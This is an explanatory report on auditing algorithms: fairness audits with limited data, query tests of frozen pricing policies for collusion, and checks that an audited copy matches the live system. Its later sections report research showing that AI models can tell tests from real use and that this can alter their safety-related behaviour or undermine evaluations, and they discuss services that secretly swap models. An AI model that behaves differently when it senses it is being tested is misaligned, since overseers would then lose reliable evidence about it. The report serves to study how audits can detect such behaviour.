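The institute also examined whom the office had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, a label that barred parents from an affordable repayment plan. These records were worse than those on the risk model. Officials had typed the label into a free-text field in no standard form, so the institute had to search for it, and it acknowledged that the search could miss some people and wrongly include others. It found the label for 3.25% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.48% of those of Dutch origin in 2014. Search errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

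### When the records are incomplete

ProPublica and the Dutch institute both had thousands of individual records. Auditors often get only a small sample, a file with missing columns or a summary table. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to see how much such limited data affects the results.

The researchers used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the state of Georgia, and the other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. For each, they trained a model on a random 70% of the people, to predict reoffending in the first case and public health insurance in the second. They kept the other 30% for the audit and repeated the procedure over 100 random splits. Estimates from the complete audit data gave a baseline range for the true gap between Black and white people. In the insurance data, the Black group also included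 Native Americans. They also made versions of both datasets with a much larger gap by reassigning people's race.

They then gave the simulated auditor one of three kinds of access:

- Confusion matrices for each group, with no individual records. Zaccour and colleagues cite the Dutch inquiry as a real example, though the institute's report describes individual records and a comparison by origin.
- Individual records with the model's predictions, or with the ability to query the model for them. ProPublica had records of this kind.
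- Individual records without predictions. The auditor knows what type of model the organisation uses and its settings, trains a copy on 70% of the records and measures the gap on the rest.

Small samples sometimes showed bias against the wrong group. The true SPD in the parole data was −0.07, where the minus sign means that Black parolees got fewer favourable predictions. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, suggested that the model disadvantaged white parolees. These rates are higher than the roughly 1% and 5% given by the standard formula for sampling error, probably because the simulation pools many different trained models and resamples each sample, which spreads the estimates out. With a gap as wide as the one in COMPAS, a wrong sign would be very unlikely at either sample size.

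Cutting the sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates inside the baseline range from 100% to 68%. A drop of roughly this size is expected, since keeping only 30% of the records makes the sampling error about 1.8 times as large. Estimates outside the range are less precise but often still lead to the right conclusion.

Missing columns are more dangerous when the auditor has to query the model for predictions. If the file lacks one important feature, such as a strong predictor of reoffending, the model gets incomplete inputs and its predictions change. Large gaps between groups then shrink towards zero, and the auditor may miss them. A missing column does no harm if the file already contains the original predictions.

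The confusion matrices remained surprisingly useful after noise was added. Organisations can protect privacy by adding random noise to each count, a technique called differential privacy. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise. At ε = 0.05, a count is typically off by about 20 people, which hardly matters when the count is in the thousands. The table below compares these noisy matrices with damaged individual records, averaging over both datasets, both sizes of gap and three measures of disparity.

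| What the auditor receives | Estimates inside the baseline range |
|---|---|
| Noisy matrices from the full audit data, ε = 0.1 | 95% |
| Noisy matrices from the full audit data, ε = 0.05 | 84% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| A random 30% of the records | 68% |
| Records with the least important feature missing | 60% |
| Records with 20% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 6% |
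| Synthetic records | 4–9% |

Synthetic records describe artificial people, generated to resemble the real ones without exposing anybody's data. These records did worst because they tended to erase the gap the auditor was looking for. The noisy matrices also did poorly when the audit data covered only 1,000 people and ε was 0.05, with just 12% of estimates falling inside the range.

Auditors without predictions measured the gap about as well as auditors with them when both used the same number of people. But the auditors without predictions also needed records to train the copy. In the parole data, they would have needed about 160% more records than the full audit set to get 90% of their estimates inside the range.

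Zaccour and colleagues' summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), advises taking a disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to understate disparities. This advice is sensible for large gaps but less safe for small ones, which looked bigger in the simulation when values were missing only from the disadvantaged group's records. The simulated auditors also had everyone's race and outcome, which many real auditors do not.

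A regulator may therefore learn more about the size of a gap from complete group counts than from an incomplete file of individual records. It still needs good individual records to investigate the cause, because the counts don't let it compare people with similar incomes or criminal histories. It should also ask for a list of the model's inputs. An auditor can count a file's rows and see which cells are blank, but can't tell that a column is missing without knowing which columns the model uses.

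## What does querying a frozen policy add?

An auditor who can query frozen copies of both sellers' policies can cut a price and see how the policies respond, whereas one with only a price log must wait for a seller to cut a price and then work out why. Because the auditor chose the price and changed nothing else, a delivery of cheap stock can't explain what follows. The auditor can also rerun the experiment from any state and, if the market is small enough, from every state.

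### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues designed the standard version of this experiment. Their simulated sellers chose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states. Each pair learned until neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods. The economists then made one seller undercut for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the undercutter returned to its own in the next period. An auditor can do the same by giving both policies the last pair of prices, recording the prices they return, and using those as the next input. Following a cut for 20 periods takes about 40 queries.

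To see whether the cut paid, the auditor adds up the undercutter's gains and losses, giving less weight to later periods:

G = Σₜ δᵗ × (profit in period t with the cut − profit in period t without it).

Here t is 0 in the period of the cut, and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, usually 0.95. For the policy that punishes once in the nine-state market, G = 0.073 − 0.95 × 0.115 = −0.036, so undercutting is unprofitable. Calculating G requires knowing demand and costs, which queries to a pricing policy can't provide.

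Calvano and colleagues knew both because they had built the market. When both sellers had settled at a price of 1.78 and one cut its price for one period, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses the same one-period cut to distinguish sellers that charge high prices whatever their rivals do from sellers that have learned to reward and punish.

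The test can give the wrong answer if the auditor forces only one of the sellers to cut its price. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an example with two prices. Both policies charge the high price unless seller 1 has just undercut seller 2, in which case both charge the low price. An auditor who makes seller 1 cut sees a price war, a recovery and a loss for the undercutter. But seller 1 never responds if seller 2 undercuts, even permanently, so these policies don't sustain the high price. The auditor would discover this by repeating the test on seller 2. The paper also recommends testing permanent price cuts and increases, since a policy may respond differently to a change that lasts.

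### Better ways to undercut

After a single forced cut, the undercutter's own policy takes over again, and that policy may be bad at exploiting the situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore looked for the best plan available to each seller. Write r(s) for the price that the rival's frozen policy charges in state s, and π(p, r) for the seller's profit at price p against a rival's price r. The value of the best plan from state s is

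V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s))],

where the pair (p, r(s)) is the next state. A computer can solve this exactly for 225 states. The single cut lost money in 92% of their 1,024 pairs, much as in the original experiment. Yet in all but one pair, at least one seller had a plan that would have earned it more than carrying on as before.

This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which reported that both sellers were already playing a best response on the realised path in about half of its runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that check as covering only one-step departures, though Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final policy. Training may explain some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell from 17.5% to 10.4%,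 but five pairs are too few to settle the matter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their learned policies, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

They also ask how much the recovery of the old price proves. Two frozen policies with a finite number of states must eventually settle into a fixed state or a repeating cycle of states, called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs there was only one attractor, so prices had to return to it after any disturbance, including a price rise. Even pairs of random policies returned to their old prices 70% of the time. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate scheme. Calvano and colleagues answered this kind of objection by pointing out that after a small cut, both sellers dropped below the price the experimenters had imposed, which a system drifting back to rest would not do. This rules out a smooth drift, but a more complicated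 series of responses could still happen to pass through low prices on the way back, regardless of who disturbed the system or why.

An auditor can also write rivals for a frozen policy to play against. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested 2,048 learned policies against a scripted seller that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the policies had undercut it. A policy that had learned to avoid punishment in general would not have undercut the seller.

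Other learning methods can produce something closer to the textbook pattern. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023, revised May 2026), Banerjee trained 100 pairs of sellers that used neural networks. Their average price was 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Banerjee then shifted the rival's price by two steps on the price grid and held it there for five periods. The seller lowered its own price by 0.057 after a cut and raised it by 0.099 after an increase, which Banerjee calls punishing cuts and accommodating increases. A policy that simply follows its rival would also move in both directions, so distinguishing punishment from following still requires calculating whether a cut is profitable. Banerjee did this for one size of cut and found it unprofitable.

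### Mapping every response

A forced cut explores one route through the policy at a time. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose mapping all of the routes, using what they call a strategy graph:

1. List every state the market can be in.
2. Ask each seller's frozen policy for its price in each state.
3. Draw an arrow from each state to the state those prices produce.
4. Follow the arrows until they repeat, which gives the attractor. If there are several, use the one in the largest connected piece of the graph.
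5. Measure the shape of that piece.

The measures are based on what a punishment scheme should look like. If sellers punish undercutting before they forgive it, most states should lead first to a punishment state and then back to the high price. In a competitive market, every state can lead straight to the competitive price.

Let V be the set of states in the largest piece, A its attractor, f(u) the state that follows u, and τ(u) the number of steps from u to the attractor. The three most useful measures are:

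- Maximum betweenness, the largest number of states whose route to the attractor runs through a single state outside it. If b(v) counts the states u, including v itself, whose route passes through v, then B = max of b(v) over all v outside A.
- Attractor in-degree, the average number of arrows that enter a state of the attractor. D = (1/|A|) × Σ of |{u in V : f(u) = a}| over all a in A.
- Average path length, the mean number of steps to the attractor. L = (1/|V|) × Σ of τ(u) over all u in V.

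The nine-state market is small enough to work through by hand. In the competitive pair below, both sellers charge the competitive price in every state. The collusive pair is the one in which the sellers punish once.

| Last period's prices | Competitive pair: next state | Steps | Collusive pair: next state | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive (1 state) | Both competitive | 0 | Both monopoly | 1 |
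| Both monopoly (1 state) | Both competitive | 1 | Both monopoly | 0 |
| Anything else (7 states) | Both competitive | 1 | Both competitive | 2 |

In the competitive graph all nine arrows enter the attractor, including its arrow to itself, so D = 9. Each state lies only on its own route, so B = 1. Eight states are one step away, so L = 8/9 = 0.89. In the collusive graph only two arrows enter the attractor, its own and the one from the punishment state, so D = 2. The punishment state lies on its own route and on those of the seven other states, so B = 8. The path length is L = (0 + 1 + 7 × 2)/9 = 1.67.

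None of these calculations uses a price. An auditor could relabel the states at random and get the same numbers, which means that the method needs no estimate of demand or costs. It also means that the numbers can't tell a high price from a low one. The same arithmetic for the other policies that fit a log of constant monopoly prices gives:

| Policy of both sellers | Attractors | B | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
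| Always charge the competitive price | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Punish once | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Punish for ever | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Copy the rival's last price | 6 | None | 1 | 0 |
| Ignore the rival and charge the monopoly price | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |

Two sellers that always charge the monopoly price produce the same graph as two that always compete. That may be the right result for an auditor looking for punishment, but the first pair's customers still pay the monopoly price. When each seller copies the other's price, the graph splits into six pieces and every state is in an attractor, so there is no betweenness to compute.

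The method's failure to detect permanent punishment is a more serious gap, because permanent punishment is the textbook way to enforce a cartel. Under such punishment, the monopoly state leads only to itself, and the other eight states form a larger piece that ends at the competitive price. The method measures the larger piece, so it classifies the outcome as competitive. Eschenbaum and Meylahn class 28 of the nine-state market's 101 equilibria (pairs of policies from which neither seller could gain by switching) as competitive, but 27 of those contain a high price that the sellers protect by permanent punishment.

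### How well the graph predicts collusion

Eschenbaum and Meylahn compared their measures with the collusion index, which is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. If a measure had a correlation of +1 or −1 with the index, plotting one against the other would give a straight line.

| Policies tested | Number | Betweenness | In-degree | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
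| Equilibria of the nine-state market | 101 | +0.94 | −0.83 | +0.87 |
| Q-learning, 15 prices | 1,800 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.57 |
| Decentralized Q-learning, 5 prices | 600 | +0.66 | −0.41 | +0.55 |
| Q-learning pairs, half of them rematched | 1,000 | +0.69 | −0.60 | +0.18 |

The correlations in the top row overstate how well the measures work, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose the measures by studying those equilibria. The 1,800 runs are a fairer test. They vary how much sellers value future profit, with δ from 0.1 to 0.95, because no run at 0.95 ended in competition. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, which is useful for deciding whom to investigate but far too weak for deciding whether they colluded. Among the most collusive runs at δ = 0.95, those with an index above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, meaning that almost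 every route back to the high price ran through a single state.

Decentralized Q-learning, a variant proven to settle on an equilibrium in certain games, gave similar results for betweenness and path length and a weaker result for in-degree.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also rematched policies from different pairs, which again brought prices close to the competitive level. Among these 500 new pairs, the correlation between betweenness and the index was only +0.06, although pooling them with 500 original pairs seems to confirm the method. The new pairs' betweenness still averaged 89 because the policies kept their old responses, even though those responses no longer supported a high price. An auditor who relied on betweenness could therefore accuse two sellers of colluding when they were competing. In-degree was a better guide, with a correlation of −0.46.

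### Putting the prices back

An auditor who knows the competitive and monopoly prices can label each attractor by its price. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou's preprint *Beyond Price Traces* (2026) does this, classifying attractors by price and by how many states lead to them. It also studies ways to remove those with high prices.

An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar procedure. It scores each attractor by how far its average price lies above the competitive level, keeps the excess over a threshold, and weights that by the attractor's share of the states. If the threshold is halfway to the monopoly price, two sellers in the nine-state market that always charge the monopoly price score 0.5, and so do two that punish once. Labelling the graph with prices therefore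 distinguishes the first pair from competitors, which the unlabelled graph can't do, but the score doesn't distinguish that pair from a cartel. Sellers that punish forever score only 0.06, because eight of the nine states lead to the competitive price. An auditor who also had a log would know that the market is in the ninth state.

Another anonymous disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), describes a repair that replaces the seller's price in each state on a high-priced attractor with the one that would earn the most immediately, then redraws the whole graph. Redrawing is necessary because the edits can create a new cycle. In the nine-state market, suppose both sellers' policies punish once, and we edit them to charge the middle price after a period at the monopoly price. The middle price triggers the punishment, the punishment leads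 back to the monopoly price, and the sellers repeat this cycle forever, charging the middle price on average. The repair may take several rounds of editing and requires access to the policy's internal values as well as its answers.

### What a graph cannot settle

Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer their method as a screen. They have no cutoff for every market, so an auditor can't say that a betweenness of 150 out of 224 is too high. A bottleneck can also have an innocent cause. If a shop's software returns to the list price whenever something unusual happens, most routes will run through the list price. The graph can't establish agreement or harm either, so investigators may do best to use it to choose which states to examine, along with evidence on actual prices and sales.

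To build the graph, an auditor needs frozen policies from all the sellers, since the next state depends on everyone's price. With only one seller's policy, the auditor can list that seller's responses but has to guess what the others would do. The auditor also needs to know which variables each policy uses, and has to assume that the frozen copies match the software in the market.

Policies that choose at random are harder to map because each state has several possible successors with different probabilities, and the measures above no longer apply as written. If the auditor can't see these probabilities, they have to estimate them by repeating the same query many times. Estimating a 10% probability to within two percentage points takes about 860 queries for a single state.

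### How fast the number of states grows

To draw the graph, the auditor needs an answer from each seller in every state. The table shows the number of states in larger markets, using the earlier formula, m^(n×l), and its last column is calculated at 1,000 queries a second.

| Sellers | Prices | Periods remembered | States | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 18 | Under a second |
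| 2 | 15 | 1 | 225 | 450 | Under a second |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 50,625 | 101,250 | Under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 11.4 million | 34 million | 9.5 hours |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 130 trillion | 519 trillion | 16,000 years |

An auditor can still handle three sellers with two periods of memory if it has the software on its own computers, but the same job would take 13 months through an interface that allowed one query a second. Other variables multiply the number of states, by 70 if the policy also uses the day of the week and ten levels of stock. The sellers' prices also don't fully determine the next day's stock, so the auditor needs a model of how stock changes.

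The sellers' learning software can't try 130 trillion states either, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect real programs to use a simplified summary of the past. Banerjee's two sellers, for example, each choose from 15 prices, so eight periods could produce more than six quintillion price histories. Their software reduces these to 375 states by recording each seller's price level, the direction of the rival's recent moves and how long they have lasted. An auditor who knows how the software summarizes the past can get the complete policy from 375 queries. The graph may still take more queries, because two histories with the same summary can lead to different states.

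### Can testing show that a policy is safe?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A thousand queries that show no sign of punishment don't prove that the next one won't. A stronger objection, from computability theory, is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a certain way. On this view, regulators can't certify pricing software by testing it.

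The objection fails for small frozen policies. If a policy has 225 states, an auditor can query every one and have nothing left to sample. The result about general procedures concerns arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, not finite tables. However, coverage is complete only if the auditor's list of states is complete. If the software also responds to the date and the auditor doesn't know it, 225 queries made on one day show only how the policy behaves on that date.

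The objection holds for large policies, and random sampling does little to answer it. Suppose an auditor queries 3,000 random states out of 11.4 million and finds no punishment. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of states contain any, but 0.1% is more than 11,000 states, and far fewer may matter. If three sellers with 15 possible prices each have settled on their prices, there are only 42 ways for one seller alone to change its price (14 per seller). If the policies punish only in the 42 states immediately after those changes, the sample has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

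Starting from the realised path is much better. The auditor finds the settled prices in the log, forces each of the 42 departures in turn, and follows each for 50 periods. This takes about 6,300 queries instead of 34 million. It covers every one-period departure from that state, but not the longer plans that were profitable for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers. It also doesn't show how the policies would behave if a cost shock moved the market elsewhere.

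### Changing one fact about an applicant

Queries can also test whether a policy's decisions about people depend on an attribute such as sex or nationality. The auditor submits an application, changes only that attribute, and submits it again. Researchers have long tested human employers in a similar way, by sending them pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If a frozen policy doesn't choose at random and its two decisions differ, the attribute changed the decision for that applicant, and the auditor doesn't need a statistical test to establish this.

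In the Dutch childcare case, the human rights institute's staff could have taken a frozen copy of the risk model, changed the nationality on each file, and rerun the model to see whether its output changed. Records alone couldn't provide that evidence.

The test can also divide a gap into parts. The invented lender refuses 48% of group B and 31% of group A. If its software takes the group as an input, the auditor can relabel all the group B applicants as group A. If their refusal rate then falls from 48% to 40%, 8 of the 17 points come directly from the label, and the other 9 from differences in income, postcode and the rest of the file. An auditor should also relabel group A as group B and report both results, because the split can depend on which group is relabelled. The second test might raise group A's refusal rate by only 4 points, if the label affects decisions mostly for people with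 low incomes and group A has fewer of them.

If the software doesn't take group as an input, changing an applicant's group label doesn't change the decision, and the lender passes with a perfect score. The lender could still refuse 48% of group B by relying on postcodes. The auditor can test whether postcodes affect the decision by changing them instead. To learn whether postcodes act as a proxy for group, the auditor needs data from outside the model on which groups live in which postcodes.

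Holding everything else fixed can hide discrimination too. Suppose hiring software marks down applicants with a five-year gap in employment, which far more women than men have. Changing "female" to "male" on a CV with such a gap makes no difference, because the software penalises the gap either way. Whether that penalty is unlawful depends on whether the employer can justify it, which querying the software can't establish.

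Some changes produce people who couldn't exist, such as a man with a record of pregnancy leave. The software's answer may then be arbitrary, since its training data included no one similar. In free text, such as a CV with no box for sex, the auditor has to change the name, the pronouns and perhaps the sports club, and the result can depend on which names the auditor picks. Using many names reduces that risk.

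The test also doesn't measure accuracy. Software that doesn't use group membership can still make more mistakes about the group's members, perhaps because the recorded facts predict repayment less well for them. To detect that, the auditor needs to know who repaid.

### How many queries are enough?

The number depends on what the auditor wants to establish. If changing the attribute would alter a fraction q of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in n randomly chosen applications is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

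n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q),

which is about 3/q. To measure a proportion q to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 1.96² × q(1 − q)/e² applications. Each takes two queries, one before the change and one after.

| Goal | Applications | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Find a changed decision if 1 in 100 would change | 299 | 598 |
| Find a changed decision if 1 in 1,000 would change | 2,995 | 5,990 |
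| Measure the share of changed decisions to within 1 point, if it is about 5% | 1,825 | 3,650 |
| Measure a gap between refusal rates of 48% and 31% to within 5 points | 1,426 | 1,426 |

The bottom row compares different people in the two groups, 713 in each, so each application needs only one query. All the query counts in the table are small compared with the regret test of Hartline and colleagues, which needs at least hundreds of thousands of pricing rounds. The counts apply when the auditor draws applications at random from the people the software actually judges. With invented applicants, an auditor can prove that an attribute affects the decision for somebody, but not how often it does so in practice.

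An auditor who chooses each query based on the previous answer can learn more from fewer queries. Suppose a lender approves applicants above an income cutoff that depends on the rest of their file. If there are 1,000 possible income levels, the auditor can find one applicant's cutoff in 10 queries by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range. Repeating the search with the applicant's group changed to B takes another 10 queries and shows how much more the applicant would then have to earn. This works only if a higher income never hurts an application, which the auditor should check with a few extra queries.

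An auditor can rarely test every possible application. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled out in about a million ways, which a computer could test, but one with 40 questions can be filled out in more than a trillion.

Software that gives different answers to the same question takes many more queries to test. Suppose a language model recommends an applicant 50% of the time under one name and 55% under another. An auditor would have to submit each version about 1,560 times, more than 3,000 queries about a single person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The same number of queries spread over 1,560 different applicants would detect an average difference of the same size, and would show whether it holds for more than one CV. If the interface also returns the model's probability for each answer, two queries per applicant are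 enough to compare the two names exactly.

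## Is the policy that was queried the one in use?

Query results describe the copy that the auditor queried. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that an authority would still need to verify that the same policy sets prices in the market. A query audit can describe the wrong thing in four ways:

- The live policy has changed since someone made the copy, because it kept learning or its owner installed an update.
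- The auditor's inputs lack context that the live system sees. If a pricing program also reads its rivals' stock levels and the auditor leaves that field blank, the answers may describe a situation that never occurs in the market.
- The auditee supplies a different version, by mistake or on purpose.
- The auditee supplies the right version, but it behaves differently during a test.

Missing context is a particular problem for pricing software. Hartline and colleagues warn that the software's live inputs may be very different from those a regulator would simulate. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a sign that companies can hide bad behaviour from tests.

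### Volkswagen in the laboratory, on the road and in the software

American regulators check a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers as it follows a fixed schedule of speeds for about 31 minutes. The test is a kind of query, since the tester chooses the input and records the response. The schedule is public so that anyone can repeat the test, which means carmakers also know it in advance.

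Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments over five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test in a state laboratory. The report did not name the makes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two worst performers were Volkswagens, and slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), list all three models. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

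| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested in the study | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hills |

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory, so a broken part was unlikely to explain their much higher emissions on the road. Cold engines didn't explain them either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. But the road measurements couldn't establish the cause. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

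Road measurements are a log, and they depend on where the car goes. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the legal limit. On flat stretches of highway with cruise control on, they stayed below the limit, so someone who had measured only those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

The study prompted federal and state investigations. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained software designed to evade the test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software, known in American law as a defeat device, turned the emission controls fully on only during testing. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars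 at about 590,000.

Contag, Li and colleagues later found the device in the engine software itself. In *How They Did It*, they analysed 924 versions and found a potential defeat device in 406. It was active in 333 of those. The versions spanned eight years and more than a dozen models. They also found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had created the device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. Exhaust measurements couldn't have shown who wrote the software. The automated search took less than two minutes per version on average, but it looked for only one known design, and the researchers found a different device, in a Fiat, by hand.

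Within a week of issuing its first violation notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) argues that systematic vehicle testing can reveal suspicious strategies. Any such programme has to include conditions that the carmaker can't predict, or it will have the same weakness as the original test.

### Can AI models tell when someone is testing them?

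Large AI models can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone programming them to do so, unlike Volkswagen's defeat device, which somebody had to write.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 746 interactions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked the models which came from tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

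These scores reflect more than the ability to recognise a test. The records of real use came from several AI models, and differences between those models accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of those records. A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not notice one unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself. They did not measure whether behaviour changed, but they cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour.

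An auditor can't rely on a model's answers to show that it has detected a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with public weights and could partly distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations using each model's internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that it had detected the test. A model that does mention being tested can also be hard to assess. The paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's answers mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

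The risk depends on the system's inputs. A pricing policy that receives only last period's two prices cannot distinguish a query from a real period, but one that also receives the time, the customer's account and the sender's address could use any of these to do so.

### Replaying the log

One of the simplest checks is to take inputs from the live system's log, run them through the copy, and compare its answers with the logged ones. If the two would differ on 1% of decisions, the chance that 300 randomly chosen replays all miss the difference is

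0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%.

If all 300 sampled decisions match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the copy disagrees with fewer than 1% of the logged decisions. For a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, almost 1,000 a year could still differ. If it is practical to replay the whole log, the auditor can do so and eliminate sampling error.

A mismatch can have several causes, and the pattern of mismatches often helps identify which one. Mismatches that all come after a certain date suggest an update. If they occur only when stock is low, the live system probably receives stock levels as an input and the copy doesn't.

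The check assumes that the log is genuine and includes every input the policy used. A company could run the doctored copy, record its answers and present the result as the log. The auditor should therefore compare the log with a record that the company doesn't control, such as customers' receipts or the price reports that German petrol stations send to the government. The auditor should also choose which entries to replay.

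Policies that choose at random need a different comparison. Suppose a seller charges one price with probability 0.8 and two others with probability 0.1 each. A perfect copy would reproduce the logged price only 66% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If the log records propensities, the auditor can compare them with the copy's probabilities. Otherwise the auditor has to compare how often each price appears, which takes many more replays.

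Even a perfect replay checks a policy only in the states that the live system visited. Suppose the cartel in the nine-state market gives the auditor doctored copies that charge the monopoly price in every state. The real policies punish undercutting, but the log contains only one state, so 300 replays test the copies in that state 300 times, and they match the log every time. The auditor would then query the other eight states and wrongly conclude that undercutting goes unpunished.

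The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping the copy and waiting. If a cost shock or a new competitor later pushes the market into a state that the original log didn't contain, the auditor can check whether the live price matches the copy's. A regulator with the legal power could also order a brief price cut in the live market. Either check covers only the states that the market then reaches, but the auditee doesn't know in advance which states those will be.

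### Tying the copy to the live system

A company can commit to a version of its policy before anyone audits it. When it deploys the policy, it runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the regulator. Changing a single character of the file would change the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. At the audit, the regulator recomputes the fingerprint from the copy it receives and compares it with the original.

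The fingerprint normally reveals nothing about the file, but small policies need extra protection. The nine-state market has only 19,683 possible policies, so a rival could compute all their fingerprints and look for the match. The seller can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping that number secret until the audit.

Commitment stops a company from preparing a cleaned-up copy once an investigation has begun, but it doesn't prove that the company ever used the policy it committed to. A company that expects an audit could commit to a harmless policy on the first day and run a different one.

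Secure hardware can close that gap. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator can't secretly alter. It computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key the chip maker built in, which is called attestation. If every live answer comes with a signed fingerprint, the auditor can check that the same version produced them all. The auditor has to trust the chip and its maker, and the fingerprint has to cover the model's weights and settings as well as its code. Live customers' requests must also go through the protected hardware, because attestation from a machine that serves only the auditor doesn't show which version customers are using.

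Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The company commits to a model and attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it from a given input. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the weights. But the proof covers only the computation, so if the company adds hidden instructions to customers' requests, the auditor will still test with the wrong inputs unless the proof shows that they were added.

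*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for language models. Zero-knowledge proofs require substantial extra computation for large models. Secure hardware reduces performance less but requires particular equipment and the provider's cooperation. A proof about a table of 225 prices would be far easier than one about a language model, so the extra computation is a weaker objection to using proofs for simple pricing software.

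None of these methods would have exposed Volkswagen. Its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the fingerprints would have matched. A fingerprint identifies which version is running, but the auditor still has to find out whether that version behaves differently during tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

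### Comparing the copy with the live service

If the auditor has an approved copy of the model and can also query the live service as an ordinary customer, they can test statistically whether the service runs the same model. Most research on this concerns companies that sell access to AI models and could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one.

Some obvious ways to check which model is answering work poorly. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish models' answers from those of compressed versions of the same models, which are cheaper to run. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is also works poorly, because models rarely state their own size correctly and an instruction hidden from the customer can make one identify itself as another company's product.

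Honest providers also differ from one another. They may change how randomly the model picks its words, discourage repetition or add standard instructions, and all of these alter the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer from the live service would be if that model had written it:

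z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²).

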